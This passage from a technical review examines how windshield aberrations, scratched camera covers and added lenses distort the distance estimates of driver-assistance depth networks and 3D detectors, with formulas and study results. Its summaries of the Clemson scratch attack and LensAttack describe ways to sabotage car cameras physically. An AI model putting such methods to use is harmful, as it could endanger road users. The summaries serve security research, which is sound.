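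A constant wedge shifts the image, while a wedge that varies across the glass gathers or spreads the rays like a weak lens. The strength of this lens is its refractive power, measured in dioptres (one divided by the focal length in metres). Tilting the glass increases this power more than it increases the deflection. In a test, tilting a 0.1-dioptre reference lens by 59.7° raised its power to 0.577 dioptres, close to the 0.56 that the formula gives for ordinary glass.

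The increase is largest in the direction of the tilt, which is vertical for a windshield. The glass therefore tends to focus vertical and horizontal detail at different distances, an aberration called astigmatism.

To describe such errors together, researchers use the wavefront. Light from a distant point reaches the car as a nearly flat wave, and uneven glass delays some parts of the wave more than others. The map of these delays, $W$, is a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials, $Z_n$, each with a coefficient $c_n$ that gives its strength:

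$$W = \sum_n c_n Z_n$$

The first-order shapes are tilts, which shift the image. The second-order shapes are defocus and two kinds of astigmatism, one along the horizontal and vertical axes and the other along the diagonals. Higher orders include coma, which makes a point of light look like a small comet, and trefoil, which gives it three corners.

A Shack-Hartmann sensor measures the wavefront with a grid of tiny lenses in front of an image sensor. Each lens focuses its own part of the wave to a spot. A flat wave puts every spot in the centre of its cell, and a locally sloping one moves the spot sideways. If a spot moves by $d$ and the tiny lens has focal length $f_s$, the local slope of the wavefront is

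$$\beta = \frac{d}{\sqrt{f_s^2+d^2}}$$

A computer then finds the coefficients $c_n$ whose combined slopes best match all the spots.

### Why a windshield can pass inspection and still blur the image

Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) write in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* that Shack-Hartmann sensors are too slow and expensive to test every windshield. Manufacturers normally measure refractive power instead, and the industry has been moving towards a second measure, the modulation transfer function. Wolf et al. argue that neither measure is sufficient.

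Refractive power is the curvature of the wavefront $W$ along one direction, or $\partial^2 W/\partial x^2$. Manufacturers specify it only horizontally and vertically, so an aberration with no curvature in either direction gives a reading of zero. Tilt and diagonal astigmatism are two such aberrations. Diagonal astigmatism is proportional to $xy$, which curves along the diagonals but is straight along both axes. A windshield could therefore meet its limit for refractive power and still smear the image diagonally.

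The modulation transfer function (MTF) gives the share of contrast that an optical system keeps at each level of detail. For a pattern of light and dark stripes with spatial frequency $k$, it is

$$\mathrm{MTF}(k)=\frac{C_{\text{image}}(k)}{C_{\text{scene}}(k)}$$

where $C$ is the contrast defined earlier for veiling glare. An MTF of 40% means that stripes with full contrast in the scene have 40% contrast in the image. The finest stripes a sensor can record need two pixels per light-dark pair. Suppliers of driver-assistance cameras have begun to set limits for stripes twice as wide, with four pixels per pair, a level of detail called half-Nyquist.

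| Wavefront error | Effect on the image | Visible in horizontal or vertical refractive power? | Changes the MTF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Shift | No | No |
| Defocus | Even blur, slight change of scale | Yes | Yes |
| Astigmatism along the axes | Blur that differs between horizontal and vertical detail | Yes | Yes |
| Diagonal astigmatism | Blur along the diagonals | No | Yes |
| Coma, trefoil | Lopsided or three-cornered blur | Only in a finely resolved map | Yes |

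Neither measure captures tilt, even though tilt is the error that moves the point where a car appears to meet the road. A map of refractive power shows how the deflection changes across the glass, but not the overall deflection.

The MTF is also a problematic measure because a windshield can raise it. Wolf and colleagues photographed a test target with and without a windshield in front of the camera. With the windshield, the MTF at the top and bottom edges of the target fell from 52% to 39%, but at the left and right edges it rose from 45% and 47% to 52% and 54%. The camera was probably slightly out of focus in that direction, and the windshield corrected it.

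If the MTFs of the windshield and camera simply multiplied, adding a windshield could never raise the result. One clear increase is therefore enough to show that a factory can't predict the sharpness of the finished system by measuring the windshield's MTF alone. A windshield that tests poorly by itself might suit a particular camera better than one that tests well. Testing the windshield and camera together would solve that problem, but fitting the windshield into the car then changes its shape and internal tension.

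The study does not show that today's windshields are too poor for cameras. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what optical quality the software needs. In a later paper, *Wavefront aberration measurements based on the Background Oriented Schlieren method*, Wolf, Thielbeer and colleagues (2024) even describe the quality requirements for these systems as exaggerated. Current limits could be stricter than necessary for some aberrations and still fail to exclude others.

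### How large the errors could be

The figures in the next two examples are arithmetic, not measurements.

Suppose the windshield has a refractive power of 0.1 dioptre at its installed angle and sits 5 cm in front of the camera. For glass of power $D$ at distance $s$, the image scale changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-sD}=\frac{1}{1-0.05\times0.1}\approx1.005$$

If the windshield gathers light enough to make objects look 0.5% larger, the height formula places a car at 40 m about 0.2 m too close. If the glass spreads the light instead, the error is about 0.2 m in the other direction. Neither error is likely to matter for braking.

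The same glass also blurs the image. Through an aperture of width $A$, a point of light spreads over a disc with diameter

$$b=fDA=1200\times0.1\times0.005=0.6\text{ pixels}$$

for a 5 mm aperture and the example camera's focal length of 1,200 pixels. That lowers the contrast of half-Nyquist stripes by only about 3%. Now take a telephoto camera with a focal length of 4,800 pixels and a 10 mm aperture. The blur grows to 4.8 pixels and almost erases those stripes. This agrees with Wolf, who reports that windshield blur was always narrower than one pixel in standard car cameras but no longer is in telephoto cameras. Cars use telephoto cameras to recognise distant objects on fast roads.

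A 0.1-dioptre error could matter more to a network that infers distance from blur. It equals the focusing error for an object 10 m away when the camera is focused at infinity. If the glass spreads the light, a car at 40 m would look as blurred as one at 8 m normally does. But the blur is around half a pixel, so an ordinary network may hardly be able to use this cue.

For the second example, a windshield bends light vertically by 1 milliradian, or 0.057 degrees. At a tilt of 60°, this requires the glass to thicken by only about 0.7 micrometres per millimetre. A camera 1.4 m above a flat road sees a ground point 50 m away at an angle of $1.4/50 = 0.028$ radians below the horizon. If the glass reduces this to 0.027, the ground-contact formula gives

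$$Z=\frac{1.4}{0.027}\approx51.9\text{ m}$$

which is 1.9 m too far. At 100 m the same deflection adds 7.7 m. In the opposite direction, it makes the point at 50 m seem 1.7 m too close.

A constant deflection acts like camera tilt, so it does not affect the height formula. It causes the full ground-contact error only if the software uses a fixed horizon, or if the glass bends light from the road but not from the horizon. The networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested corrected only partly for tilt, so they would probably have some of this error.

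### Networks tested with simulated windshields

*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023) measured how two networks respond to windshield blur. The first, HRNet, processes an image at several resolutions in parallel. In this study it was trained on KITTI for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road or car. The second network, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, performs segmentation, detects blocked parts of the image, recognises traffic lights and signs, and draws 3D boxes around vehicles.

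The researchers simulated windshields with random amounts of defocus and the two kinds of astigmatism. For each combination, they calculated the spot that a point of light would produce, then blurred the test images with it. They also measured the wavefront of a real windshield with a Shack-Hartmann sensor and confirmed that the simulation reproduced its measured MTF. This gives the blur a firmer physical basis than a generic filter has. The simulation left out tilt because tilt doesn't blur an image, so it doesn't cover the ground-contact error in the second example.

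Both networks became less accurate as the aberrations increased, and defocus did more harm than astigmatism. The study plots the decline but gives no single figure for it. For comparison, it cites Krebs, Müller and Braun, who found in 2021 that windshield aberrations reduced the accuracy of traffic-sign classification by up to 10%. Kong and colleagues' tests of depth networks had already shown how much the effect of blur can vary between designs, so the traffic-sign result can't be used to estimate the loss in depth accuracy.

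The simulated aberrations are hard to relate to windshields on the road. The coefficients for the CARIAD network ranged from minus one to plus one wavelength of light. For green light and a 5 mm aperture, one wavelength of defocus corresponds to about 0.6 dioptres (again by calculation), six times the power in the first example. The researchers also sampled severe and mild aberrations equally often, whereas a factory presumably produces far more mild ones, so the average loss in the simulation is not an estimate of the average loss in cars.

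Of the outputs in these tests, the CARIAD network's vehicle boxes come closest to distance estimation. The researchers scored the boxes by average precision, then combined the results from all five tasks into one score. That score fell, but it doesn't show whether the network missed vehicles or misplaced them, or how large any position errors were in metres. Chang and Wetzstein measured depth errors with simulated aberrations, but only in networks trained with those aberrations.

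Segmentation accuracy also depends on the aberrations in the training images. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, trained a network on images from A2D2, an Audi dataset recorded without a windshield, with simulated aberrations added. On 1,350 test images, the average overlap between predicted and true areas was highest, at 67.3%, when the aberration matched the average level in the training images. Accuracy was slightly lower with perfect optics. A replacement windshield that is optically better than the original could therefore make a network slightly less accurate.

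This study also compared quality measures, using a correlation that reaches 1 when a measure fully determines the network's accuracy. The MTF at half-Nyquist scored 0.54, while the Strehl ratio, which compares the area under the MTF curve with that of a perfect lens, scored 0.75. Severe blur can make contrast vanish at one level of detail and partly return at a finer one, so a single point on the curve can be misleading. Under mild aberrations, the half-Nyquist value still worked well.

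### Overconfidence under blur

Blur can also make a network's confidence scores misleading. Suppose a network labels 100 pixels with 90% confidence each. If its confidence is accurate, about 90 of the labels should be correct. The expected calibration error sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

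where $n_m$ is the number of predictions in group $m$ and $n$ the total. HRNet's error, averaged over classes, was already 15.6% without any aberration. As Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor increased the aberrations, its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy, so it became increasingly overconfident.

The 2024 study tried to correct this with a method called temperature scaling. A segmentation network calculates a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ first changes the confidence without changing which class comes out on top:

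$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first class a probability of 88%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 73%. The simplest version uses one temperature for all images. The researchers compared it with a second network that chooses a temperature for each image, and with a version that also receives an estimate of the defocus and astigmatism.

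Choosing a temperature for each image reduced the calibration error by over 1%. Adding the aberration estimate reduced it by about another 0.025%. That further gain was statistically significant for moderate and severe aberrations but not for nearly perfect optics.

Wolf, Braun and Ulrich argue that such a small gain matters by multiplying it by the lifetime distance of 10 million cars, which gives an extra safety margin of 500 million km. This conversion is unconvincing because the calibration error describes the confidence of pixel labels, and a small improvement in it doesn't make a corresponding share of the distance driven safe.

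Both studies tested confidence in pixel labels rather than distances, so applying their results to 3D detection is an extrapolation. A 3D detector could similarly assign too much confidence to a car's estimated distance when the image is blurred, and GUPNet's method of lowering the scores of uncertain detections would then give less protection.

### What camera calibration can and cannot correct

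Camera calibration, which is separate from correcting a network's confidence, determines the direction in the scene that each pixel represents, usually from images of a target with known dimensions. Calibrating with the windshield in place can remove constant shifts and distortions, including the 1.9 m error in the second example.

The ordinary pinhole model isn't enough to describe distortion from glass in front of the camera. In *Distortion Estimation Through Explicit Modeling of the Refractive Surface*, Pável, Sándor and Csató (2019) report that protective glass can distort the image heavily and that software must correct this in a separate step. Their method traces rays from the camera through a model of the glass to a target, compares the predicted image with the real one, and uses a neural network to estimate the shape of the glass. They tested it on synthetic and real images.

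Wolf proposes measuring the deflection at many points instead. A camera photographs a fine pattern with and without the windshield, and the displacement of each part of the pattern shows how the glass bends light there. Software in the car could then use this map of deflections to correct every image in real time. Wolf developed the method because, according to the dissertation, current industry measuring systems can't record the deflections as the car's own camera would see them.

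Blur is harder to correct than distortion because calibration can move a pixel to its proper place but can't separate light from neighbouring points that has mixed on the sensor. Software can partly reverse a known blur, but windshield blur varies across the image, so Wolf considers the calculation too demanding for current on-board computers. Wolf recommends stricter limits on the glass instead. Those limits could conflict with other requirements, such as how the windshield breaks when a head strikes it.

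A calibration also applies only to the windshield and camera it was made with. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original windshield bent light up by 1 milliradian and its replacement bends it down by the same amount. If nobody recalibrates the camera, the old correction has the wrong sign, and the total error is 2 milliradians. In the example camera, a ground point at 50 m would appear at either 46.7 m or 53.8 m, depending on the direction of the change. Wolf's observation that every windshield has its own aberrations is a good reason not to reuse a calibration after the windshield is replaced.

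Temperature can change the optics of both the windshield and the camera. Wolf, Braun and Ulrich list windshield heating, sunlight and ageing among the causes of changing aberrations, but their experiments simulate the aberrations and do not measure these causes. Inside the camera, heat can move the lens relative to the sensor. For example, an aluminium lens holder 10 mm long expands by about 9 micrometres when it warms by 40 °C. In the A2D2 camera, which has an f/1.8 lens and pixels 3 micrometres wide, that movement would blur a point over about 1.7 pixels if nothing compensated for it. It would change the image scale by only about 0.2%, which would shift the estimated distance of a car at 40 m by less than 10 cm. Lens designers choose materials whose expansion partly cancels, so the real blur should be smaller.

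## Experiments with scratched camera covers and added lenses

None of the windshield studies measured how many metres a fault in the glass adds to a car's estimated distance, but such measurements exist for scratches. In a June 2026 paper accepted for the 2027 NDSS security symposium, He et al. at Clemson University tested how scratched camera covers affect depth maps and 3D boxes. They wanted to know whether someone with brief access to a parked car could scratch a camera cover so that the car gets distances wrong. For ordinary wear, their control tests are more informative than the attack itself, because in them the scratches were random, the lights were off or both covers were clean.

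### Why a scratch needs a bright light

A scratch scatters too little light to matter unless the source, such as a headlight or the sun's reflection on a bumper, is far brighter than the scene around it. He et al. treat each scratch as a straight line and project it onto the image. The scattered light forms a streak along this line, centred on the point closest to the light's own image. The streak is weaker when the light is farther from the line, so a scratch can be harmless under one headlight and conspicuous under another. If the light comes from the car ahead, the streak also moves across the image with that car, whereas a spot of mud stays in the same place.

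The streak's length comes mostly from blur, because each point of the out-of-focus scratch spreads into a disc. For a distant focus, the formula in the study simplifies to

$$\ell \approx \frac{fA}{d}$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the streak, $f$ the focal length, $A$ the width of the aperture and $d$ the distance from the scratch to the aperture. In the Clemson experiments, the aperture was 3 mm wide and the scratch 13 mm away. With the example camera's focal length of 1,200 pixels, the streak would be about 280 pixels long, three times the height of a car at 20 m. The same scratch on a windshield 50 mm away would leave a streak of only about 70 pixels.

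For the simulations, the researchers drew streaks onto finished photographs. If $I$ is the brightness of a pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and $M$ is the strength of the streak there, the new brightness is

$$I' = 1-(1-I)(1-M)$$

This formula brightens dark areas most. If the shadow under a car has a brightness of 0.05 and the road beside it 0.30, a streak of strength 0.5 raises them to 0.53 and 0.65 and cuts their contrast from 0.71 to 0.11. A streak across the bottom of a car could therefore wipe out the dark edge that van Dijk and de Croon found important to MonoDepth. Like the other overlays on finished photographs, this one leaves out any change in the camera's exposure.

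### Simulated scratches and depth networks

The simulations used 33 scenes from the nuScenes validation split, with 892 labelled frames, 507 by day and 385 at night. In each frame, the researchers hand-marked the bright spots on one vehicle. At night these were mainly headlights, and by day they were reflections from the body or windshield.

He and colleagues tested the depth networks MonoDepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth on images from the front camera, using lidar for the true distances. Each simulated pattern had two scratches and stayed unchanged while the camera followed one car for 3 to 20 frames. The researchers optimised patterns to make that car seem closer or farther, and tried 20 randomly placed patterns as a control.

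| Network | Light | Error on clean images | Mean shift, random scratches | Shift, optimised to seem closer | Shift, optimised to seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | +9.6% | −3.0% | −20.3% | +14.3% |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −11.2% | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | Day | +6.6% | −1.1% | −15.7% | +11.5% |
| md4all | Night | +13.9% | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.4% | −0.6% | −9.3% | +5.0% |
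| DCPI-Depth | Night | +2.9% | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

These shifts are in addition to the error on clean images. For a car 20 m away, the largest optimised shifts correspond to 6.5 m closer and 7.2 m farther, and the largest mean shifts from random scratches to 1.6 m closer and 1.2 m farther.

He and colleagues describe the random shifts as 4 to 10 times smaller than the optimised ones. That is roughly right only for the direction in which each network is easier to mislead, where the ratios run from about 4 to 15. In the harder direction, patterns optimised to make cars seem farther away at night shifted MonoDepth2's estimates by 8.5%, hardly more than the 7.8% shift towards the camera that random patterns caused.

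Random scratches also shifted the estimates of MonoDepth2 and md4all by less than these networks' average error on clean images. At night, MonoDepth2 already placed cars 11% too close, and random scratches increased this to 19%. They reduced md4all's average overestimate from 13.9% to 10.6%. DCPI-Depth's small errors on clean images can't be compared with the other networks' errors because its output has no fixed scale. The researchers scaled it for each car using lidar points from the area around the car, which a vehicle without lidar couldn't do.

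Whether a streak makes a car seem closer or farther seems to depend mainly on the network. At night, random scratches made MonoDepth2 and md4all underestimate the distance to cars, but made DCPI-Depth overestimate it. The researchers also tested night-time patterns on networks other than the ones they had optimised them for. Patterns made for md4all shifted MonoDepth2's estimates by −19.1%, while patterns made for the other five networks in the study all shifted DCPI-Depth's by +8% to +16%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the larger of two results for each pair of networks. The same scratch might therefore cause needless braking in one car and late braking in another that runs different software.

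### Simulated scratches and 3D detectors

The detection tests used three monocular 3D detectors (FCOS3D, PGD and OVM3D) on images from the front and back cameras. In these tests, the estimated distance is the distance from the camera to the centre of the predicted box.

| Detector | Light | Error on clean images | Mean shift, random | Shifts, optimised | Cars lost, random | Cars lost, optimised |
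|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Day | +2.7% | +0.2% | −2.1%, +3.4% | 14.6% | 8.1% |
| FCOS3D | Night | −0.3% | +1.3% | −1.7%, +6.5% | 23.6% | 0.2% |
| PGD | Day | +2.2% | 0.0% | −2.1%, +2.9% | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| PGD | Night | −0.8% | +0.8% | −1.9%, +6.2% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| OVM3D | Day | −4.0% | −0.5% | −4.3%, +3.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| OVM3D | Night | −7.2% | −0.4% | −7.5%, +8.5% | 14.3% | 0.8% |

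The detectors' distance estimates shift much less than those of the depth networks. The largest shift is 8.5% with optimised scratches and 1.3% with random ones. On clean images at night, OVM3D already placed cars too close by nearly as much as the largest shift, so scratches optimised to make cars seem farther away left its average estimate just 1.4% too far, closer to the truth than before. Even when the researchers chose a new pattern for every frame, which is impossible with a real scratch, the largest shift was under 16%. He et al. suggest that detectors are steadier because they use whole objects and have learned the usual size of cars.

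Random scratches did much more harm, causing the detectors to lose 11% to 18% of the cars by day and 14% to 24% at night.

The optimised scratches caused losses of 6% to 8% by day and under 1% at night, partly because the researchers penalised patterns that made a car vanish. They wanted cars to stay visible but appear at the wrong distance. When they tried night-time patterns on detectors they had not optimised them for, the detectors lost between 7.5% and 52.4% of the cars. The average distance of the remaining cars shifted by 2% at most, so on these detectors the optimised scratches behaved much like random ones.

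The researchers counted a car as lost if the detector reported nothing, if no prediction overlapped the car's outline well enough, or if the best match coincided too closely with another vehicle. A distance error that placed one car on top of another could therefore count as a loss and be excluded from the average shift.

He and his colleagues consider a confident but wrong distance more dangerous than a missed car. That may be true of a deliberate attack, but in these simulations accidental scratches mostly caused missed cars. The published percentages don't distinguish a car missed in one frame from a car missed for a whole sequence.

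### Scratched covers in front of real cameras

For the physical tests, He and colleagues mounted two identical cameras one above the other on a tripod about 1.4 m high, with their lenses 3 cm apart. Each camera had a removable cover 1 mm thick, made of acrylic or glass depending on the test. One cover had an optimised scratch pattern and the other was clean. The synchronised cameras filmed a white SUV in an open area next to a parking lot.

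This setup resembles the wet and dry lenses that Porav and colleagues used, and it also lacks a measurement of the true distance. Each shift is the difference between the scratched camera's estimate and the clean camera's, so it leaves out any error the two cameras share.

In one experiment, the cameras and the SUV stood still while the angle of the main light varied, and the detector OVM3D estimated the distance to the SUV. By day, the scratched cover made the SUV seem up to 13.0% farther away when the light was 15° from the camera's axis, with another peak of 9.3% at 45°. With the clean camera, OVM3D's estimates fluctuated by less than 1%, and it always detected the SUV. At night, OVM3D failed to detect the SUV in the scratched view when the headlights pointed almost straight at the camera.

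In another experiment, the researchers ran md4all and OVM3D on recordings of the SUV driving towards the cameras. The shift reached nearly 30% by day when the SUV was about 20 m away, or nearly 6 m. But elsewhere the paper gives the shift as about 4.7 m (24% of 20 m) by day and 7.0 m (35%) at night, so it's unclear whether the effect was larger by day or at night. The shifts are of the same order of magnitude as those in the simulations.

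In these tests, the researchers took the distance to the nearest vehicle OVM3D detected as its estimate for the SUV. If OVM3D missed the SUV but detected a parked car behind it, the miss could look like a large distance error. Md4all's results don't have this problem, because the researchers averaged its depth estimates over a marked area around the SUV.

Two control tests with the approaching SUV help to separate the effect of the streak from other causes. In the first, the scratched cover stayed in place but the SUV's lights were off. The average difference between the cameras over the whole approach was +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D, and neither camera lost the SUV in any frame. Even though the scratch was optimised, it was almost harmless with the lights off. This is the study's best evidence that scratches matter only under bright lights.

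In the second control, both covers were clean. The two cameras' estimates agreed to within about 1.5% by day, but at night they differed by 3.3% for md4all and 5.7% for OVM3D. He and colleagues suspect that headlight beams reach the two cameras at slightly different angles and produce different flare in each. The 3 cm difference in the cameras' heights doesn't explain why the estimates differ more at night, because it would have the same effect by day. It is 2% of the cameras' height, so by the ground-contact formula it would change the estimated distance by about 2%.

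The night-time difference between the two clean cameras is too small to explain a shift of 30%, but for md4all it is 3.3%, the same as the average shift from random scratches in the simulation. With this rig, the researchers couldn't have distinguished a physical effect of that size from the difference between the cameras.

### One scratched camera in a stereo pair

A second camera does not necessarily solve the problem. He et al. recorded a scene with an Intel RealSense stereo camera, first with clean covers on both lenses and then with a scratched glass cover on one of them. In the streaked area, the camera measured a continuous surface about 2 m away, but the true surface was 21 m away.

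A surface at 2 m shifts about ten times as far between the two images as one at 21 m. If a streak appears in only one image, the software may match it to the wrong place in the other.

This is a far larger error than any in the single-camera tests, and it would make a vehicle brake for an obstacle that isn't there. DoubleStar also produced false obstacles, but only with strong lights aimed at the cameras. Ordinary scratches might also mislead a stereo camera, since any streak that appears in only one image could be mismatched. However, the researchers tested only one scene with one scratched cover, and they did not test a random scratch.

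### What the random scratches show about ordinary wear

The random scratches come closest to ordinary wear. Their small average shifts could hide large errors for individual cars, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average. If half the cars seemed 32.4% farther away and the other half 20% closer, the average would be +6.2%, the figure for DCPI-Depth at night. The published standard deviations, which are below 3 percentage points, don't rule this out because they measure variation among the 20 random patterns, not among individual cars.

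A side test with MonoDepth2 suggests that large errors may not be very rare. When the researchers chose from only 20 candidate patterns for each sequence, the night-time shift was −23.9%, compared with −7.8% for an average random pattern. If those candidates were similar to random scratches, about one random pattern in 20 would make a given car with its headlights on seem roughly a quarter closer. This is only a rough estimate, because the candidates may not have been a fair random sample. Choosing among 20 patterns to make cars seem farther away produced a shift of only +5.7%. For this network, ordinary scratches therefore seem more likely to cause needless braking than late braking.

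Other results suggest that large errors require fairly specific scratch placement. When the researchers moved the optimised scratches sideways by a tenth of the range they considered, MonoDepth2's daytime shifts shrank from −20.3% to −8.4% and from +14.3% to +1.2%.

An unlucky placement can matter even if it is rare, because a scratch can stay on a camera for years and be lit by thousands of headlights from different directions. He et al. make this point about attacks, where the target has to pass through the critical position only once while the scratch is there. The same reasoning applies to accidental scratches. The share of encounters with a shift of more than, say, 20% is therefore more useful than the average shift. The simulations could provide that share, but the published tables contain only averages.

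The simulated scratches also differ from real wear in ways that could make them either too harsh or too mild. They were all straight, only their placement was random, and the researchers adjusted the streaks' appearance to match their own camera and cover. Years of car washes probably leave many fine, curved scratches, which might spread a headlight into a general glow instead of a sharp streak. He and colleagues report that the attack fails once enough other lights also produce streaks across the target. A glow might similarly prevent a consistent distance shift, but it could still hide the car.

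In each frame, the researchers had also marked a bright spot on the target vehicle. The losses of 11% to 24% therefore apply to cars with bright lights or reflections, seen through scratches like the simulated ones, and not to all traffic. Nobody has measured how often those conditions coincide on the road.

The largest gap is that the random scratches were only simulated. The engraved covers carried optimised patterns, so the physical tests don't show that an ordinary scratch causes a distance error or makes a detector miss a car. The researchers had optimised those patterns on nuScenes images rather than recordings of the white SUV, so a pattern evidently doesn't need to be fitted exactly to one scene. The same rig could test ordinary scratches directly and fairly easily if worn covers from used cars replaced the engraved one, a lidar measured the true distances, and the camera recorded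 oncoming headlights at night.

He and colleagues did not examine cameras behind windshields, which need a separate test. They point out that the curvature of the glass, its coatings and its distance from the camera could all change the streak. By their formula the streak would be shorter, but a windshield also exposes a larger area of glass to stones, grit and wipers. Their results apply more directly to cameras with an exposed lens or a cover just in front of it, such as many reversing cameras.

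### Lenses that change the size of objects

Unlike a scratch, which adds light to the image, an added lens changes the size of objects in it. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) placed ordinary lenses in front of cameras to make depth networks misjudge distances, a method they call LensAttack. An extended version of the paper, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), adds a model of blur and a driving simulation. The lenses were far stronger than any plausible windshield fault, so the experiments don't reproduce ordinary wear, but they help set an upper limit on the effect of changed magnification.

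A concave lens makes objects look smaller and so farther away. If its focal length is $F$, ignoring the minus sign that concave lenses conventionally have, and it sits at a distance $b$ in front of a camera with focal length $f_c$, the formula in the paper is approximately

$$Z' \approx Z\left(1+\frac{b-f_c}{F}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the true distance and $Z'$ the distance that the car's size in the image suggests. With a 20 cm lens placed 12 cm in front of the camera, and the 26 mm that Zhou and colleagues use for $f_c$, a car at 6 m should appear to be at 8.8 m. A convex lens, in the arrangement that worked in practice, does the opposite and makes the car look larger and closer.

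The published "error rates" of LensAttack are easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues define the rate as

$$\frac{|\text{estimated distance}-\text{intended distance}|}{\text{intended distance}}$$

where the intended distance is the one the formula above predicts. A low rate therefore means that the lens fooled the network as planned. The average of 11.48% for concave lenses does not mean that distances were wrong by 11%. The average for convex lenses, 29.84%, has the same meaning, and it also leaves out cases in which detection failed.

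The intended distances for one of the cameras, an iPhone 12 Pro Max, are questionable. The 26 mm focal length used to calculate them is almost certainly the phone's film-camera equivalent, not its real focal length, since the phone is much thinner than 26 mm. With a real focal length of about 5 mm, the formula gives 9.5 m instead of 8.8 m.

The raw estimates are more useful. The table shows MonoDepth2's estimates with a concave lens 12 cm in front of either the phone or a camera on the roof of a 2017 Chevrolet Bolt.

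| Focal length of the added lens | True distance | Intended distance | Estimate, phone | Estimate, car camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lens | 6 m | – | 6.9 m | 6.5 m |
| No lens | 9 m | – | 9.9 m | 8.6 m |
| No lens | 12 m | – | 12.7 m | 11.7 m |
| 50 cm | 6 m | 7.1 m | 6.9 m | 5.5 m |
| 50 cm | 9 m | 10.7 m | 10.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 50 cm | 12 m | 14.2 m | 14.5 m | 10.6 m |
| 20 cm | 6 m | 8.8 m | 6.9 m | 5.1 m |
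| 20 cm | 9 m | 13.2 m | 13.6 m | 10.6 m |
| 20 cm | 12 m | 17.6 m | 16.7 m | 12.3 m |

The phone's estimates at 9 and 12 m matched what the optics predict fairly well. Compared with no lens, the 20 cm lens raised the estimate by 37% at 9 m and 32% at 12 m, but had no effect at 6 m. On the car camera, the same lens raised the estimate by 23% at 9 m and only 5% at 12 m. At 6 m it lowered the estimate by 21%, whereas the optics predict an increase.

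Blur is one possible reason. The view through the added lens and the rest of the scene need different focus settings, so one of them is always out of focus. The lens also covered only part of the image at this distance, so the road and other cars around it appeared at their normal size.

Zhou and colleagues' simulations, which left out blur, support the second explanation. When they enlarged the whole image by a quarter, MonoDepth2's estimate of the distance to a car fell from 21.1 m to 16.4 m, close to the 16.9 m expected from the change in size alone. When they shrank only a circular area containing a car to 60% of its size, the estimate rose from 14.0 m to just 14.8 m, far less than the 23.3 m expected from size alone. Van Dijk and de Croon similarly found that shrinking a car has little effect on its estimated distance if it still meets the road at the same point.

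Enlarging had a stronger effect. When a car was enlarged to three times its size, again with the rest of the image unchanged, its estimated distance fell by 54%, from 24.7 m to 11.4 m. The distortion of 117% listed in the paper is the change in disparity, which is inversely proportional to distance.

The weakest lens is the most relevant to windshields. Its focal length of 50 cm corresponds to 2 dioptres, 20 times the power of the example windshield. With this lens 4 cm in front of the camera, close to the 5 cm in that example, MonoDepth2's estimates changed by at most about 4% for both cameras and all three distances. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a windshield's magnification is unlikely to cause a dangerous error by itself. The 4% figure does not include the ground-contact errors from a windshield that bends light up or down.

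## When a distance error changes what the vehicle does

A depth network can place a car 30% too far away without changing how the vehicle drives. Before the brakes respond, software compares the new estimate with earlier frames, may check it against other sensors, and plans to leave extra distance. The software estimates the distance again a fraction of a second later. Whether an error changes the vehicle's behavior depends on how much of the error remains after these steps.

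### Between the estimate and the brakes

Tracking software predicts where an object should be from earlier frames, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In its simplest form,

$$\hat Z = Z_{\text{pred}} + K\,(Z_{\text{meas}} - Z_{\text{pred}})$$

where $K$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the new measurement gets. With $K = 0.3$, a single frame that puts a car at 26 m instead of 20 m moves the tracked distance by 1.8 m, and the next frames pull it back. If the 6 m error persists, the tracker absorbs 83% of it after five frames and 97% after ten, which takes less than a second at the frame rate of the nuScenes cameras. Tracking therefore helps against flicker, but very little against a smear or streak that stays.

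Some systems brake according to the time left before a collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. If both numbers come from the same camera, a constant percentage error cancels out. A car that seems 36% too far away also seems to approach 36% too fast, so the calculated time is still correct.

A distance error that changes during the approach does not cancel out of the time-to-collision calculation. Suppose the error grows from zero at 50 m to +30% at 30 m while the vehicle drives at 20 m/s. In that second, the estimated distance falls from 50 m to 39 m, so the closing speed seems to be 11 m/s. The software therefore calculates 3.5 seconds to collision instead of 1.5. Scratches could plausibly cause errors like this, because the shift in the Clemson experiments changed with the angle of the light.

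### A stopped vehicle ahead

The distances in this example are calculated, not measured. A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle. It takes 0.5 seconds to react, brakes at 6 m/s² and aims to stop 2 m short. It covers 10 m while reacting and 33.3 m while braking. With the 2 m margin, it must start to react when the stopped vehicle is 45.3 m away.

If every distance estimate is wrong by a constant fraction $e$, the car begins to react when the true distance is $45.3/(1+e)$. Its speed at impact is then

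$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\left(\frac{45.3}{1+e} - v\,t_r\right)}$$

where $v$ is the initial speed, $a$ the braking rate and $t_r$ the reaction time. If the expression under the root is negative, the car stops in time.

The third column of the table assumes that the car brakes at a constant 6 m/s² once it starts braking. The last column assumes that the car keeps recalculating how hard it must brake to stop 2 m short of the other vehicle's estimated position, up to a limit of 8 m/s².

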